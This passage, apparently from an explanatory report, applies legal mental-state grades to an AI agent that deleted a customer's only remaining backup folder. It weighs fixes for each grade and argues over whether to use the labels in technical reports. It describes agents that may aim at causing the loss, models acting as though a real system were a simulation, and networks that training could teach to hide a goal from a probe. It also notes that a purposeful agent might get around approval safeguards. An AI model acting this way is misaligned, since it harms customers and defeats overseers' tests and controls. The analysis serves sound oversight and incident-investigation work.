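| Purpose | The loss attracts the agent | Change the objective, or the training that produced it | Deleting scores 7 without the attraction, so it compresses |
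| Knowledge | The loss counts for too little | Raise its weight from −1 to −3 | Deleting scores 7.03, so it compresses |
| Recklessness | The agent accepts too much risk | Forbid deletion while its estimate of the risk exceeds, say, 5% | It has to check for another copy or compress |
| Negligence | The agent does not notice the risk | Teach it to read inventories, or prompt it to look for other copies | It now sees the risk, but may still accept it |

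The repairs for knowledge and recklessness overlap. With a weight of −3 on the loss, the reckless agent would also check for another copy, as long as checking took little effort. But no weight would help the negligent agent, because it never includes the loss in its sum. Teaching that agent to notice last copies may not be enough. If it then gave the loss a weight of −1, it would score deletion at 9.01 and knowingly delete the folder. Its grade would rise from negligence to knowledge, and the customer would still lose the folder.

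A wrong label could therefore do damage. Suppose the developer mistakes the long-shot agent, which wants the loss but is unsure of causing it, for a negligent one, and trains it to recognise last copies. The training makes the agent better at causing the loss it wants. Its estimate of success rises from 0.6 to 0.99, and its score for deleting rises from 8.2 to 8.98. The opposite mistake, retraining a careless agent to remove a malicious goal it never had, would waste effort and leave its blind spot in place.

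Something like this could have happened with Anthropic's incidents. The July explanation was that the models falsely believed they were in a simulation. That would suggest giving them clearer signs of when a system is real, but clearer signs did not make Claude Mythos 5 stop more often in the reruns. The September diagnosis calls for a change in training instead.

If developers train the agent until a probe for purpose stops firing, they may have removed the goal, or they may have taught the network to represent it in a form the probe misses. They should keep at least one test out of training so they can tell which happened.

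Keeping deleted folders for thirty days, or requiring a person's approval before the agent erases anything permanently, would protect the customer in all four versions of the case. These precautions are the sensible first step because they work while the investigation is going on. They do not replace finding out whether the agent was aiming at the loss, since a purposeful agent might look for a way around them.

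### Should investigators use the legal labels?

There is a good case for leaving words such as "reckless" out of a technical report. The label adds a judgement about whether the risk was justified, which cannot be measured, and omits information a developer needs, such as whether the agent put the risk at 6 per cent or 60. It also means different things to different readers, as Anthropic's broader use of "recklessness" shows. Headlines that an agent "knew" may also draw attention away from the people who released it.

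The best argument for keeping the labels is that they help investigators see which differences matter. Without the distinction between purpose and knowledge, investigators might not think to test whether the agent would still delete the folder if the data were safe. Jurors may also find a familiar word easier to use than a list of probabilities and intervention effects. And if the Senate bill does refer to an agent's recklessness, a court will have to apply the word anyway.

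These arguments support using the grades to choose the tests, but not to report the results. American federal courts have a similar rule in criminal trials, where an expert witness may not give an opinion on whether the defendant had the mental state that the offence requires. For the backup case, the investigator could report the agent's estimated probability of loss, the probe's calibration error, the false-alarm rate on similar inventories, and how often the agent deleted the folder after each intervention. The report should also list the tests that failed. Lawyers in Delaware and Missouri could then argue for different grades without disputing the measurements.
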